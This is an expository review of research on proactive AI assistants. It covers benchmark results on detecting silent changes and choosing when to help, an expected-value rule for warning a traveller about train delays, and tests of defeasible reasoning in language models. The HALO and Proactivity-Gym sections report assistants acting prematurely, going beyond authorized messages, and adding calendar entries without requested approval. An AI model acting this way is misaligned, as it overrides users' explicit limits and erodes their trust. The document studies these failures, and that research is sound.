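Notifications contain only what an app's makers choose to send, so the Alibaba system treats them as partial evidence and gathers more when needed. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) tests how well models handle changes when no notification comes. It has 200 simulated tasks, such as planning a family trip or following a rental dispute, with a median length of 29 days. The model can use simulated email, calendars, airlines, banks and other services. About a fifth of the 7,453 scripted events change the simulated world without notifying the model. For example, an airline's system may mark a flight as delayed, which the model can detect only by checking the booking again.

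Other problems exist from the start. In one task, the user is taking his parents to Japan for twenty days. His mother's passport will expire too soon for her to enter the country, and his diabetic father needs a doctor's letter to carry insulin on board. The user mentions neither problem, so the model has to find them in the background material.

Seven models scored between 21.1 and 32.5 out of 100, with Claude Opus 5 highest. They passed between 18.5 and 32 percent of the checks that depended on carrying a change through to the rest of the plan. They also did worse later in a task. Claude Opus 5, for example, passed 52 percent of the checks made at each stage in the first third, but 37.7 percent in the last third. The totals are low partly because the graders require particular kinds of lasting record, and the models almost never produced the most demanding ones. The scores for handling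 changes are approximate because the researchers categorized checks by keywords in the checks' names. Still, the models routinely missed silent changes, which suggests that they treated old readings as current for too long.

### Obstacles in documents and changes in chats

Sometimes the user's files already contain evidence of an obstacle. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE, a test of 1,000 cases. In each case, the model receives about eighty emails, calendar entries and other documents belonging to an invented office worker. A few of these documents contain evidence of one important obstacle, such as a colleague who hasn't delivered a document. The model has to find them, identify the obstacle and choose the one action out of about twenty-five that would resolve it. In this example, the right action might be to send the colleague a reminder,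 and a plausible wrong choice would be to complain to management.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, each scoring 0.40 out of 1 for choosing and specifying the action, with half credit for answers that left out some details. GPT-5 was better at finding the documents, but the two were almost equal at identifying the obstacle (0.42 and 0.43). When models misidentified an obstacle, they got the root cause wrong about three quarters of the time and often blamed the wrong person. When they identified it correctly but failed to resolve it, they had more often left out or garbled the details needed to carry out the action than chosen the wrong action, which was rare.

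These models are more than a year old, and the comparison with people is limited. Three people averaged 0.71 for identifying the obstacle and 0.67 for the action, but they read summaries of the relevant documents with all the others removed. PROBE also contains an obstacle in every case, so it can't show how often a model would report one that doesn't exist. It also doesn't require a model to foresee anything that the files give no sign of.

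*ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) measures false alarms. Its models process a user's instant messages as they arrive and update a timetable by adding, changing or deleting events. The test uses 1,249 synthetic chats in which people negotiate plans, change their minds and discuss other things. A timetable counts as correct only if every detail of every event is right.

GPT-5.1 produced correct timetables in 26.7 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for people. The strict scoring explains part of the gap, since GPT-5.1 got 57.3 percent of individual events right. But the models also made unnecessary changes. When the messages called for no change, people never altered the timetable, while GPT-5.1 did so 24 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 96.5 percent of the time. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to consider first whether any action was necessary considerably reduced its unnecessary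 changes, although the paper's text and its results table give different figures for the improvement.

Cancellations were particularly difficult because people often only imply them. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 54.1 percent of them, but only 38.4 percent of its deletions were correct. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, caught only 47.3 percent, but 97.1 percent of its deletions were correct. In one example, a user named Jerry says that he won't be attending an activity. The assistant should delete it from his timetable, but GPT-5.1 only removes Jerry from the list of participants. This records his absence but leaves the activity on his timetable, as if the default conclusion that he will attend still held.

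### Intentions that wait for an opportunity

An assistant may also need to foresee an opportunity. Suppose someone runs out of oat milk in the morning and walks past a grocery store two days later. To give a useful reminder, the assistant must remember the first event during the second, though the two have little in common. Psychologists call this ability in humans prospective memory. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a version for assistants that observe daily life through wearable cameras, microphones and phone notifications.

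When their system stores an event, it also records situations and times in which the event might matter again. For the oat milk, one such cue could be "the user is near a grocery store." Later, the system compares the current situation with both the events and these cues. It also links each stored event to later ones that change or resolve it, such as someone else in the household buying milk. The need for milk is thus a persistence default, and the link records what ended it.

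Xu and colleagues tested this with CPMBench, a set of 1,000 timelines of 200 events each. On average, more than a hundred unrelated events separate the moment an intention forms from the moment when the assistant must decide whether to help. Each scenario comes in four versions:

| Version | What happens | Should the assistant help? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The intention forms, remains open, and the user can now act on it | Yes |
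| Negative | The intention forms, but there is no opportunity to act | No |
| State change | A later event resolves the intention before the opportunity comes | No |
| No formation | The opportunity comes, but the intention never formed | No |

An assistant that reminds people to buy milk whenever they are outside a grocery store would do well on the first version and badly on the last two.

ProMemAgent scored 75.2 on a measure that combines how many intentions a system helped with and how much of its help was correct. GPT-5.4, reading the whole timeline, scored 65.5. GPT-5.4 helped with more of the intentions, 77.2 percent against 66.7 percent, but it spoke up in 24 percent of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 4.3 percent for ProMemAgent. The comparison somewhat favors ProMemAgent, because the researchers trained its decision-making model on other scenarios from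 the same benchmark. When they left three categories of daily life out of that training, ProMemAgent still scored 74.0 on them.

The researchers then tested the system with parts removed. Without the search based on cues, the system retrieved the event behind an intention only 26 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for the full system. Without the links between events, it retrieved just as many of these events and helped with just as many intentions, but its false alarms rose from 4.3 to 14.7 percent. In the state-change cases, removing the links also reduced how often it found both the original event and the one that resolved it, from 72 to 38 percent. An assistant that remembers the need for milk but not the purchase will keep reminding the user to buy it, and outdated memories of the user cause similar problems in long conversations.

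Most of these results come from written descriptions of what a camera and microphone would record. On 500 timelines with actual video and audio, ProMemAgent's score fell to 65.5 and GPT-5.4's to 55.2.

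## When is a possible event worth mentioning?

An assistant that finds a possible disruption to Ana's trip must decide whether to tell her. Listing every signal fault, sick driver and landslide that might delay the 2:05 would make the answer to her question hard to find, but if the assistant leaves out a serious risk, she will assume there is none. Joshi's duty to block false conclusions isn't enough to decide which risks to mention, because a small risk of delay doesn't make "the 2:05 will be on time" false. The assistant needs a rule based partly on what Ana could do with the warning.

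### What a warning is worth

Suppose that being late for the meeting would cause Ana 100 units of inconvenience. Taking an earlier train would remove the risk but cause her 10 units, mostly from waiting around. Reading a warning would cause her 1 unit, for the attention it takes. These figures are invented, and only their ratios matter. Ana has thirty-five minutes to spare, so the relevant probability is that of a delay longer than thirty-five minutes.

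Without a warning, she takes the 2:05, and her expected loss is 100 times that probability. With a warning, she takes whichever train has the lower expected loss, but the attention the warning takes adds 1 to her loss.

| Chance of a long delay | Expected loss without a warning | Ana's choice after a warning | Expected loss with a warning | Net benefit of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | The 2:05 | 6 | −1 |
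| 11% | 11 | The earlier train | 11 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | The earlier train | 11 | 9 |

At 5 percent she wouldn't change trains, so the warning only costs her attention. At 20 percent, changing trains saves her 10, and she is 9 better off after paying for the warning. In general, with *p* for the probability, the assistant should warn her when

*p* × (cost of being late) > (cost of the earlier train) + (cost of hearing the warning)

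which gives a threshold of 11 divided by 100, or 11 percent. Between 10 and 11 percent she would change trains if she knew the risk, but she would save less than the warning costs her.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If Ana were going to a job interview and being late would cost her 1,000, a 1.1 percent risk would be enough to justify a warning. If she were meeting a friend for coffee and being late would cost her 15, the assistant should warn her only if the risk was above 73 percent. The threshold also depends on how much the remedy reduces the risk. If the faulty signal could also delay the earlier train, so that switching only halved her risk, the threshold would double to 22 percent. Once the earlier train has left, a warning can't help her catch it, however likely the delay.

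### When the plan stays the same

A warning may seem useful even if Ana keeps to her plan. In *Now that you mention it*, Franke and de Jager (2008) consider this objection to their measure of relevance, which gives no value to information that doesn't change a person's choice of action. They accept that becoming more certain of a choice can matter a great deal, and that their measure leaves this out.

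Often, though, the person does change something that the calculation left out. Suppose Ana could halve the harm of being late by asking the organizer to put her item last on the agenda, and asking counts as a loss of 1. At a 5 percent risk, her expected loss would then be 1 for asking, 2.5 for possible lateness and 1 for the warning. The total of 4.5 is slightly less than the expected loss of 5 if nobody warned her. Having this option lowers the threshold from 11 to 4 percent. Before deciding that a warning is useless, an assistant should consider such small adjustments as well as the obvious change of train.

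Mentioning a risk can also benefit Ana even if she does nothing about it. She may like to know where she stands, or she may resent finding out later that the assistant knew of a risk and kept quiet. The rule can include a value for this, but if that value always outweighs the attention a warning takes, every possible landslide becomes worth mentioning again. The assistant therefore needs some evidence that she wants this kind of information, and a direct question is good evidence. If she asks what could go wrong, she has already chosen to give the answer her attention, so it should include the 5 percent risk.

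### Possibilities the listener had not considered

The calculation assumes that a warning leaves Ana with an accurate idea of the risk. But she may not have been thinking about delays at all, and she may draw conclusions from the assistant's decision to mention them.

Franke and de Jager distinguish being unaware of a possibility from being uncertain about it. In their example, Little Bo Peep looks for her lost keys in several places and gives up. Little Jack Horner then asks whether she left them in the car, and she goes straight out to look. If she had thought there was even a small chance they were there, she would already have checked. She had acted as if she were sure they weren't in the car, although she had never considered the question. Franke and de Jager call this an implicit belief and note that such beliefs are typically assumptions that things are normal. They resemble default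 conclusions that nobody has consciously drawn.

The model combines the possibilities that a person's information hasn't ruled out with a filter that hides those she isn't considering. At first, Bo Peep's information allows five places, including the car and the sugar jar, but the filter hides these two. After her search, her information leaves only the car and the sugar jar, while the filter still shows only the three places she has searched. She is stuck because no place is both possible and visible to her. Jack's question stops the filter from hiding the car, which gives her one place to look. He has told her no facts, and a car horn outside could have had the same effect.

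A new possibility can also make a person question something they have already accepted. Someone told that a student will study late in the library may assume that the library is open. If somebody then mentions that it might be closed, the listener has to ask whether the original statement depended on that assumption. Franke and de Jager point out that a speaker might even take back her own statement for this reason, without learning any new fact. Likewise, an assistant that has said "you get in at 3:10" may need to qualify its answer when Ana asks about strikes, even if it has no news of one.

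### What a mention suggests about the odds

Listeners can also infer how likely a possibility is from someone mentioning it. In *The Relevance of Awareness*, Franke and de Jager imagine Bob planning to bake a cake for Alice's birthday. The cake is worth 1 to him if she likes cake and 0.5 if she doesn't, while baking nothing is worth 0. Alice then says that the eggs might be off. A cake made with rotten eggs is worth −5.

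Suppose Bob is certain that Alice likes cake. If *q* is the chance that the eggs are off, baking is worth (1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 1 − 6*q*, so it remains the best choice until *q* reaches one sixth, or about 17 percent. Below that level, Alice's remark wouldn't change what he should do. If Bob assumes that she had a good reason to make the remark, he can infer that she thinks the chance is higher than one sixth. He may then adopt her opinion if he thinks she knows about the eggs.

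Ana could reason in the same way about her assistant. If she knows that it warns her only when the risk is above 11 percent, she can conclude from "the 2:05 might be late" that the risk is above 11 percent. An assistant that says the same thing at 5 percent leads her to a false conclusion, even though the sentence is true.

The inference is weaker when the speaker lacks relevant knowledge. In another of Franke and de Jager's exchanges, Alice asks whether shortbread will set off Bob's allergies, and he replies that he is allergic only to nuts. Her question doesn't suggest that a reaction is likely, because he knows more about his allergies than she does. She is only making sure that he has thought of them. A friend who asks Ana whether she has allowed for delays may also just be checking her plans. But if an assistant with live railway data asked, Ana would expect it to have a reason for mentioning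 delays.

### Why stating the obvious can mislead

Mentioning something that people would have taken for granted can make them doubt that it usually happens. *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences* (Kravtchenko and Demberg, 2022) reports three experiments that tested what readers conclude from such remarks. In one story, John comes home with groceries, and his roommate Susan tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers then rated how often John usually pays, from 0 ("never") to 100 ("always").

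Each experiment had 700 participants, who read a selection from 24 such stories. For each story, some participants gave ratings with the remark and others without it, so nobody was comparing a new answer with an earlier one. The experiments differed only in how the speaker presented the information.

| Presentation of the predictable event | Average rating without the remark | Average rating with it |
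|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.79 | 72.37 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.71 | 73.84 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.59 | 80.30 |

Readers who saw the remark thought John paid less regularly. Kravtchenko and Demberg argue that the remark would be pointless if he always paid, so readers revise their assumption that he does. When readers already knew from the story that John was usually broke and often didn't pay, the remark was informative and hardly changed their ratings. The effect was stronger for more predictable events, with no sharp boundary between events worth mentioning and those too obvious to mention.

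The exclamation mark and "Oh yeah, and" produced similar drops, while a plain full stop produced a much smaller one. A separate notification with a sound may therefore suggest more than the same words added quietly to an answer, though these experiments didn't test notifications.

The stories also included less predictable events, such as John buying apples. Mentioning one of these slightly raised its rating in two of the experiments, by about five points at most in the ordinary stories. The readers learned that John had bought apples at least once, whereas people who read a warning learn only that something could happen, so this result isn't direct evidence that warnings make people overestimate risks.

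Such studies inferred people's reasoning from their ratings without asking them what they had concluded, as *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?* notes. A reader who gave a lower rating may have decided that John often avoids paying, or may just have become less sure about him.

Still, the results suggest two ways an assistant could mislead a user. If it tells Ana "Your train is running today", she could wonder whether the train often doesn't run. "Your train could be late" is true of every train, so she may look for a reason the assistant mentioned it and conclude that hers is unusually likely to be late.

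Overreacting to a warning can do more harm than the interruption itself. Suppose the true risk is 5 percent, but the warning leads Ana to believe it is 20 percent. She takes the earlier train, giving up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. Her net expected loss is 5, plus 1 for the attention the warning took, so she is 6 worse off than if she had not been warned. If only half the people in her position overreact, the average loss is still 3.5.

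The assistant can reduce this harm by giving the probability and its practical meaning, as in "There's about a one in twenty chance of missing the start, so I'd still take the 2:05." That would be a good answer if Ana asked about risks, but otherwise it takes her attention without improving her plan. At 20 percent, giving the probability also helps, because a vague "might" could make the risk seem too small to act on.

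### When an alert justifies an interruption

The rule for Ana's train comes from work on computer interfaces in the late 1990s, when programs had begun to interrupt users with messages and offers of help. Horvitz (1999) listed the main problems with such programs, including poor guesses about what users wanted, too little attention to the costs and benefits of acting, and bad timing. In a paper that first appeared in the same year, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out when a computer should tell someone about a new email. Their rule is

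net value of an alert = expected value of the alert − expected cost of the interruption

and the computer should send the alert when the result is positive.

How much harm an interruption does depends on what the person is doing, which the computer has to guess. Horvitz and colleagues proposed using the user's calendar, the sounds in the office and the programs in use to estimate how likely the user is to be in a meeting, in casual conversation or doing focused writing, among other activities. The expected harm is the average harm of an interruption across the possible activities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Ana is drinking coffee, when a warning would do 1 unit of harm, and a 20 percent chance that she is talking to a client, when it would do 6. The expected harm is 2, and the threshold for warning her rises from 11 to 12 percent.

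An alert about something the user would find out anyway, such as a new email, is worth only what she gains by learning of it sooner. Suppose an email has a 30 percent chance of being urgent, and each hour's delay in reading an urgent email does 20 units of harm. The expected harm is then 6 units an hour. If the user would otherwise look in half an hour, an immediate alert prevents 3 units of expected harm, which justifies an interruption that does 2. If she would look in ten minutes, the alert prevents only 1 unit, and the computer should wait.

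Ana may also check her train herself. If there is a 60 percent chance that she will do so and learn of the risk before the earlier train leaves, a warning makes a difference only 40 percent of the time. At a 20 percent risk, the warning's expected saving falls from 10 to 4, which still exceeds its cost of 1. The threshold for warning her rises to 12.5 percent.

Horvitz and colleagues simplified their email calculations by assuming that losses from delay grow at a constant rate, though they allowed for other patterns. Ana's losses would depend on a deadline instead. If the earlier train leaves at 1:35, she is ten minutes from the station and she has a call until 1:00, a warning at 1:00 helps her as much as one at noon. The assistant should wait until the call ends, provided it keeps track of the time. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) similarly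 recommends interrupting people between tasks or during routine ones to keep disruption low.

Combining messages can also help. Suppose two messages are each worth 0.7 to the user, and an alert containing either one causes 1 unit of disruption. Neither message justifies its own alert, but if one alert containing both causes 1.2 units, it is worth sending because the messages' combined value is 1.4. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding the values can exaggerate the benefit when the messages concern the same subject. Combining messages also wouldn't justify including the warning about a 5 percent risk if it wouldn't change any of Ana's choices, because the warning would have no value.

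A system may also have options besides speaking and staying silent. In a lecture on Horvitz's work, Mutlu describes two probability thresholds that separate doing nothing, starting a dialogue and acting without asking. For example, an assistant that isn't sure whether Ana cares about arriving on time could ask her. To change her booking, it would need to be more certain about what she wants and have her permission.

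### Help that comes too early or goes too far

These calculations need probabilities and costs that a real assistant must infer from scattered evidence. In *HALO*, a test from October 2026, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, asked people to judge how well current models decide when to help. Its 400 scenarios cover four kinds of need:

| Kind of need | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dependency | Something required for a future activity is missing |
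| Blockage | An activity has started and can't continue |
| Risk | Something bad could happen but hasn't happened yet |
| Opportunity | An optional benefit is available, and ignoring it causes no loss |

The scenarios involve fifty invented people and ten areas of life, from travel to personal finance. Each scenario has four to six events in apps such as email, calendar, chat and a digital wallet. At a chosen point, a model receives the events so far and can search the person's database and files. It must then take one action or none. The action can be a reminder, a draft, or a step such as sending a message or making a payment.

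Pei and colleagues collected 800 responses from each of ten models. Twenty judges, whom they describe as experts, decided whether each response was acceptable. Doing nothing counted as acceptable when the situation didn't yet call for help. Judges who rejected an action also recorded whether it was too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88 percent of its responses acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.75 percent and Grok 4.7 with 65.25 percent. The best open-weights model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 56.63 percent, and the weakest, GPT-OSS-20B, reached 30.38 percent. Across all models, the kind of need made little difference, with judges accepting 56 percent of responses to risks and 54 to 56 percent of responses to the other needs.

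Of the 3,575 responses the judges rejected, 2,188 (61.20 percent) came too early, did too much, or both. Premature help was almost three times as common as late help. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rates of premature and excessive help, and each took no action in about 30 percent of cases. Qwen 3.8 27B almost always acted, so it never stayed silent when it should have helped, but judges accepted only 55.13 percent of its responses.

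A comparison of two Gemini models shows how restraint can help. In the 623 cases where Pei and colleagues had responses from both, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted almost 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its share of acceptable actions was 5.94 points higher, but its share of acceptable silences was 20.71 points lower, so its total share of acceptable decisions was 14.77 points lower. In a similar comparison, however, Qwen 3.8 27B acted more often than the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B and got better verdicts. The models in each pair also differed in other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of acting more often.

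Well-timed help could still fail. Among well-timed reminders that failed, 52.81 percent offered too little, for example by restating a problem without giving the person a way to deal with it. Among failed but well-timed actions with outside effects, 76.28 percent went too far. In one case, the files authorized a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers." Qwen 3.8 27B sent exactly that, and the judge accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 found the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the judge rejected its message as excessive.

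Judges accepted 59 percent of reminders from models that had read relevant records or files, compared with 40.8 percent from models that had not. The difference shrank to about nine points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same point in a scenario and allowed for differences between models. A model that hadn't checked might tell Ana, "Your train might be late," while one that had could tell her, "A signal fault is holding up trains on your line, but you can still catch the 1:35."

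The 61.20 percent figure measures premature responses in constructed scenarios, not how often assistants interrupt people too early in ordinary life. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the scenarios and was instructed to include in each one a point when help would be premature and a later point when it would be too late. Pei and colleagues then sampled responses from throughout the scenarios. A different mix of early and late points would probably have produced a different share of premature responses. Two human reviewers approved 214 of the 400 scenarios without further review, a third approved another 75, and the remaining 111 needed revision.

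Only one person judged each response, so the results also don't show how often another judge would have disagreed. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their judges had broadly similar backgrounds and that people differ in how much initiative they welcome. The same judge assessed all the models' responses to a given scenario, which makes the comparison between models fairer, but that judge's preferences may not have been typical.

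A small Qwen model trained on 7,600 of the human judges' verdicts correctly predicted 56 percent of the other 400. The judges had accepted about 55 percent of all responses, so a program that always answered "acceptable" might have done nearly as well. The poor result could reflect inconsistent judgments, a weak model or both.

HALO therefore provides good evidence that these models often help too soon or too much in situations built to test their timing. It can't show whether they would use the right threshold for Ana, because the judges assessed whole responses without estimating the probabilities and consequences behind them. Each test also started from scratch, so an unwelcome reminder couldn't affect how the person responded to the next one.

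### How unwanted help affects later warnings

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, which was built to follow such effects over time. Its ten scenarios each last seven to ten simulated days, and a model plays the user with one of three sets of preferences. The assistant's earlier actions affect what happens later. Some scenarios include opportunities that have already passed, for which the right response is to do nothing.

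Oh and colleagues tested 23 pairings of nine models with software that gives them access to tools. They scored the quality of the assistant's work, how well it decided which tasks to do now and which to postpone, and how far it went without approval compared with what the user wanted. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 out of 100 for its work, but it made the right scheduling decision only 51.7 percent of the time and matched the user's preferred level of initiative 52.4 percent of the time. Every other model scored below 20 percent on scheduling. The models ran without extended reasoning in the main tests. In a separate test, more reasoning raised the quality of GPT-5.6 Sol's work from 50.0 to 58.9, but its trust scores leveled off.

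Proactivity-Gym can measure consequences that HALO leaves out, but it relies more on models to simulate users and judge the results. This is a particular problem for measuring trust, because the judging models tended to give high trust ratings to assistants that did good work, even if they had ignored the user's wishes about approval.

Oh and colleagues showed 30 students and professionals written accounts of an assistant's behavior. In one, a user had asked the assistant to get confirmation before adding study sessions to her calendar. It later added a session that fitted her schedule, but did so without asking. When an assistant went from respecting such preferences to violating them, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When it returned to respecting them, trust rose by 1.27 points. In a sequence where the assistant behaved well, then badly, then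 well again, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, although participants rated its last action as appropriate.

Timing also affected whether they wanted help. They accepted help in only 26.7 percent of cases when it was correct but competed with their current work, and in 97.8 percent when it was prepared while they were away, even though it needed correcting the next morning. Even when immediate help would take ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline, 64.4 percent preferred to have the work done later. An assistant can't postpone a warning about the 2:05 until the next morning, but it can compare train times during Ana's call and tell her about them afterward.

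These were reactions to written accounts, and the violations concerned acting without approval, so they don't show how much trust an unnecessary warning destroys. If people start to ignore warnings, the loss could be substantial. Suppose Ana acts on 90 percent of warnings, so a warning about a 20 percent risk saves her 9 on average, before subtracting the attention it takes. If a needless warning about a 5 percent risk lowers that figure to 80 percent, the next useful warning will save her only 8. The needless warning takes 1 in attention and reduces the later benefit by another 1.

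### Learning one person's threshold

People differ in how much they mind interruptions. If a warning took 5 units of Ana's attention instead of 1, her threshold would be 15 percent. Few people could give an assistant such numbers, so several researchers have tried to infer them from behavior. Hui and Boutilier (2006) designed a help system for text editing that distinguished the user's lasting traits from temporary states. It estimated both from the user's actions, then calculated the expected benefit of offering different kinds of help or none.

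*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in Coco, an assistant that watches a person's computer screen and decides when to offer help. Coco treats an accepted offer as well timed and a dismissed one as a mistake. It then uses these examples to revise its instructions or to train the part of the model that makes the decision. That model can run on the user's own machine, so recordings of the screen don't have to leave it.

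A system that learned only from these responses could avoid mistakes by making fewer and fewer offers. Coco therefore also searches its records for times when it stayed silent but the user later seemed to need help, such as when they repeated the same operation, got stuck or asked an AI system for assistance. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are only possible missed opportunities, since the user might not have wanted an interruption.

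Ten people used Coco for a week. Its average F1 score, which rewards a system for offering help only at the right times, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. In a larger simulated test, adaptation raised the scores of three models from 0.12–0.19 to 0.35–0.48. The simulated users ranged from people who wanted as much automation as possible to people who preferred to learn by doing the work themselves. Another model decided when each simulated user would want help, so the user study is better evidence about real preferences, even though it was smaller.

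Learning from dismissals is riskier when the assistant warns about uncommon events. If Ana's train has a 20 percent chance of a long delay, she may dismiss the warning, take the 2:05 and arrive on time, even though the warning was worth giving. An assistant that treats her dismissal as proof that the warning was a mistake will gradually stop warning her about risks she would do better to avoid. It can learn from her behavior how much she dislikes interruptions and early trains, but it should estimate the chance of a delay from the railway's records.

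## Do language models revise a conclusion when an exception arrives?

The assistant has told Ana that the 2:05 will get her to the meeting. If the operator then reports engineering works on the line, the assistant should take that answer back, whether or not it warned her about delays. Since 2020, researchers have built a series of tests to see whether language models make this kind of revision. The results depend on how clearly a test states the exception, how much a model reasons before answering, and sometimes on the test designers' debatable choice of which answer to count as correct.

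### From everyday sentences to invented animals

In 2020, Rachel Rudinger and colleagues introduced δ-NLI, in which a model classifies whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens an everyday conclusion. This requires knowledge of the world as well as reasoning. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, give the example of Rob, who is supposedly late for work because he missed the bus. Learning that he rides a bike to work weakens this explanation more than learning that he rides a tricycle, because adults don't commute by tricycle. A model that misses the difference may reason poorly or may lack the relevant knowledge about tricycles.

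Xiu, Xiao and Liu (2022), in *LogicNMR*, tried to remove this confusion by stating the default rules in each problem and then updating the facts over several rounds. The models performed significantly worse when tested on how well they generalized and whether their answers were based on a proof.

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) presents Belief-R, a test based on an experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. In one item, a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she does have one. The model should conclude that she will study late. The test then adds that she will study late if the library stays open. Most people now say that she may or may not study late, since a closed library would stop her. In a second version, the added condition is that she has textbooks to read. That would be another reason to study late, so the original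 conclusion stands. The model has to work out whether the new condition is a further requirement or an alternative.

The Belief-R score averages a model's accuracy on items where the conclusion should change and its accuracy on items where it should stay. The best of about thirty models scored around 50 percent. A program that drew the right conclusion at first and never revised it would also score 50 percent, because it would correctly answer all the items where the conclusion should stay and none of the others. Models that did better on one kind of item generally did worse on the other.

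But the test question is what "necessarily" follows from the premises. Deductively, the first two premises still imply that the student will study late, whatever the third adds. People give the expected answer because they treat the first premise as a default rule with an unstated condition. A model that keeps the conclusion may be taking the question literally. Belief-R is therefore better evidence of whether models interpret "if" as people do than of whether they can withdraw a conclusion they have treated as a default.

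The DEFREASING test has about 95,000 questions about invented animals, so that models can't answer from facts learned in training. In one example, cats sleep in trees and a Wumox is a cat, which suggests that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The model then judges how a further fact affects that conclusion. Adding that cheetahs are cats that don't sleep in trees weakens it, adding that leopards are cats that do strengthens it, and adding that cats also sleep in beds has no effect. The best of twelve models reached an overall F1 score of only about 0.64, and models generally recognized strengthening facts better than weakening ones.

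Some of the answers Allaway and McKeown expect are open to dispute. Koalas, which sleep in trees but aren't cats, count as strengthening the conclusion about Wumoxes, while dogs, which aren't cats and don't sleep in trees, count as irrelevant. Allaway and McKeown rely on research in which people found arguments with more diverse evidence stronger, but acknowledge that many other factors may influence people's judgments. Other tests have the same problem. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 21 patterns of inference, including the one about the Quaker Republican, and treats only 15 as uncontroversial. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) compared seven models with people instead, and found that the models responded to exceptions in ways similar to people but could not be relied on to reason consistently.

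*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on four of the older tests for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that reasons at length before answering.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LogicNMR | Apply stated default rules as the facts change | 94.1 |
| δ-NLI | Judge whether a sentence strengthens or weakens an everyday conclusion | 82.4 |
| DEFREASING | Judge how a fact affects a conclusion about an invented kind of thing | 70.0 |
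| Belief-R | Tell a further requirement from an alternative | 49.9 |

A small model can now almost solve the test that states its rules and exceptions explicitly. On Belief-R, the same model does no better than the best models of 2024 because it almost never changes its original conclusion. The DEFREASING score is harder to interpret. Deveci and colleagues compared twelve model configurations, and those that did better on the team's own test of defeasible reasoning tended to do slightly worse on DEFREASING.

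### Facts revealed one at a time

A fixed set of questions becomes less useful once it leaks into later models' training text. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) therefore uses a program that generates new conversations on demand, about things with names like Kitylu and Zibber.

A typical conversation might begin by stating that the Zibber is a tool, that tools are generally made of titanium, and that titanium objects generally float. The model has to judge the claim that the Zibber floats, and at this point the correct answer is "yes." It then receives updates one at a time. After each one, it says whether the information so far supports the claim, answering "yes," "no" or "unknown." An update that the Zibber is an exception to the rule about titanium changes the correct answer to "no," while an update that it is red leaves the answer the same.

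Some conversations use chains of default rules like this one, occasionally with two experts who disagree and a statement of which expert is more reliable. Others use nested categories, arranged in a single line or a branching tree. In a tree, an exception on one branch must not affect the others.

A program computes the correct answer after every update, using only the links revealed so far. It lets specific information override general information. If two sources conflict and neither is more specific, the correct answer is "unknown," as a cautious reasoner would say about the Quaker Republican. Sadhu and colleagues generated 900 conversations with 18,390 questions and tested nine models on them, running one, Qwen3-32B, both with and without extended reasoning.

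The bias gap measures confirmation bias on turns where the model had just answered "yes." It is the model's accuracy when the new fact supports the claim minus its accuracy when the new fact defeats it. A model that is equally accurate in both cases has a gap of zero.

The table gives the results in percent. The first four columns of figures concern default rules. The fourth of these comes from a separate question, asked after each update, about whether the new fact strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect.

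| Model | Correct after support | Correct after defeat | Bias gap | Called the defeat "weakening" | Bias gap with categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 93.5 | 64.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 67.0 | 80.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 66.8 | 95.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8 | 38.1 | 59.7 | 0.0 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 54.8 | 85.1 | 36.4 |
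| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 54.9 | 22.4 | 66.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 8.8 | 97.0 | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0 | 86.8 | 8.2 | 88.7 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 95.4 | 96.1 | −0.7 | 73.2 | 30.7 |

GPT-5.1 almost never gave the correct answer after a fact overturned the default conclusion. Of the 19 gaps that Sadhu and colleagues could test, 17 were statistically significant. The models' accuracy hardly changed when they generated new conversations from twenty random seeds. Replacing the invented names with real ones, such as "mandolin," made no consistent difference for default rules, but all seven models in that comparison did better on branching categories with real names.

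Every model had instructions to output only the answer word, and GPT-5.1 ran without extended reasoning. Its 3.5 percent result therefore shows what it does when it must answer immediately. Few assistants have that restriction in ordinary conversation, such as when someone asks about a train.

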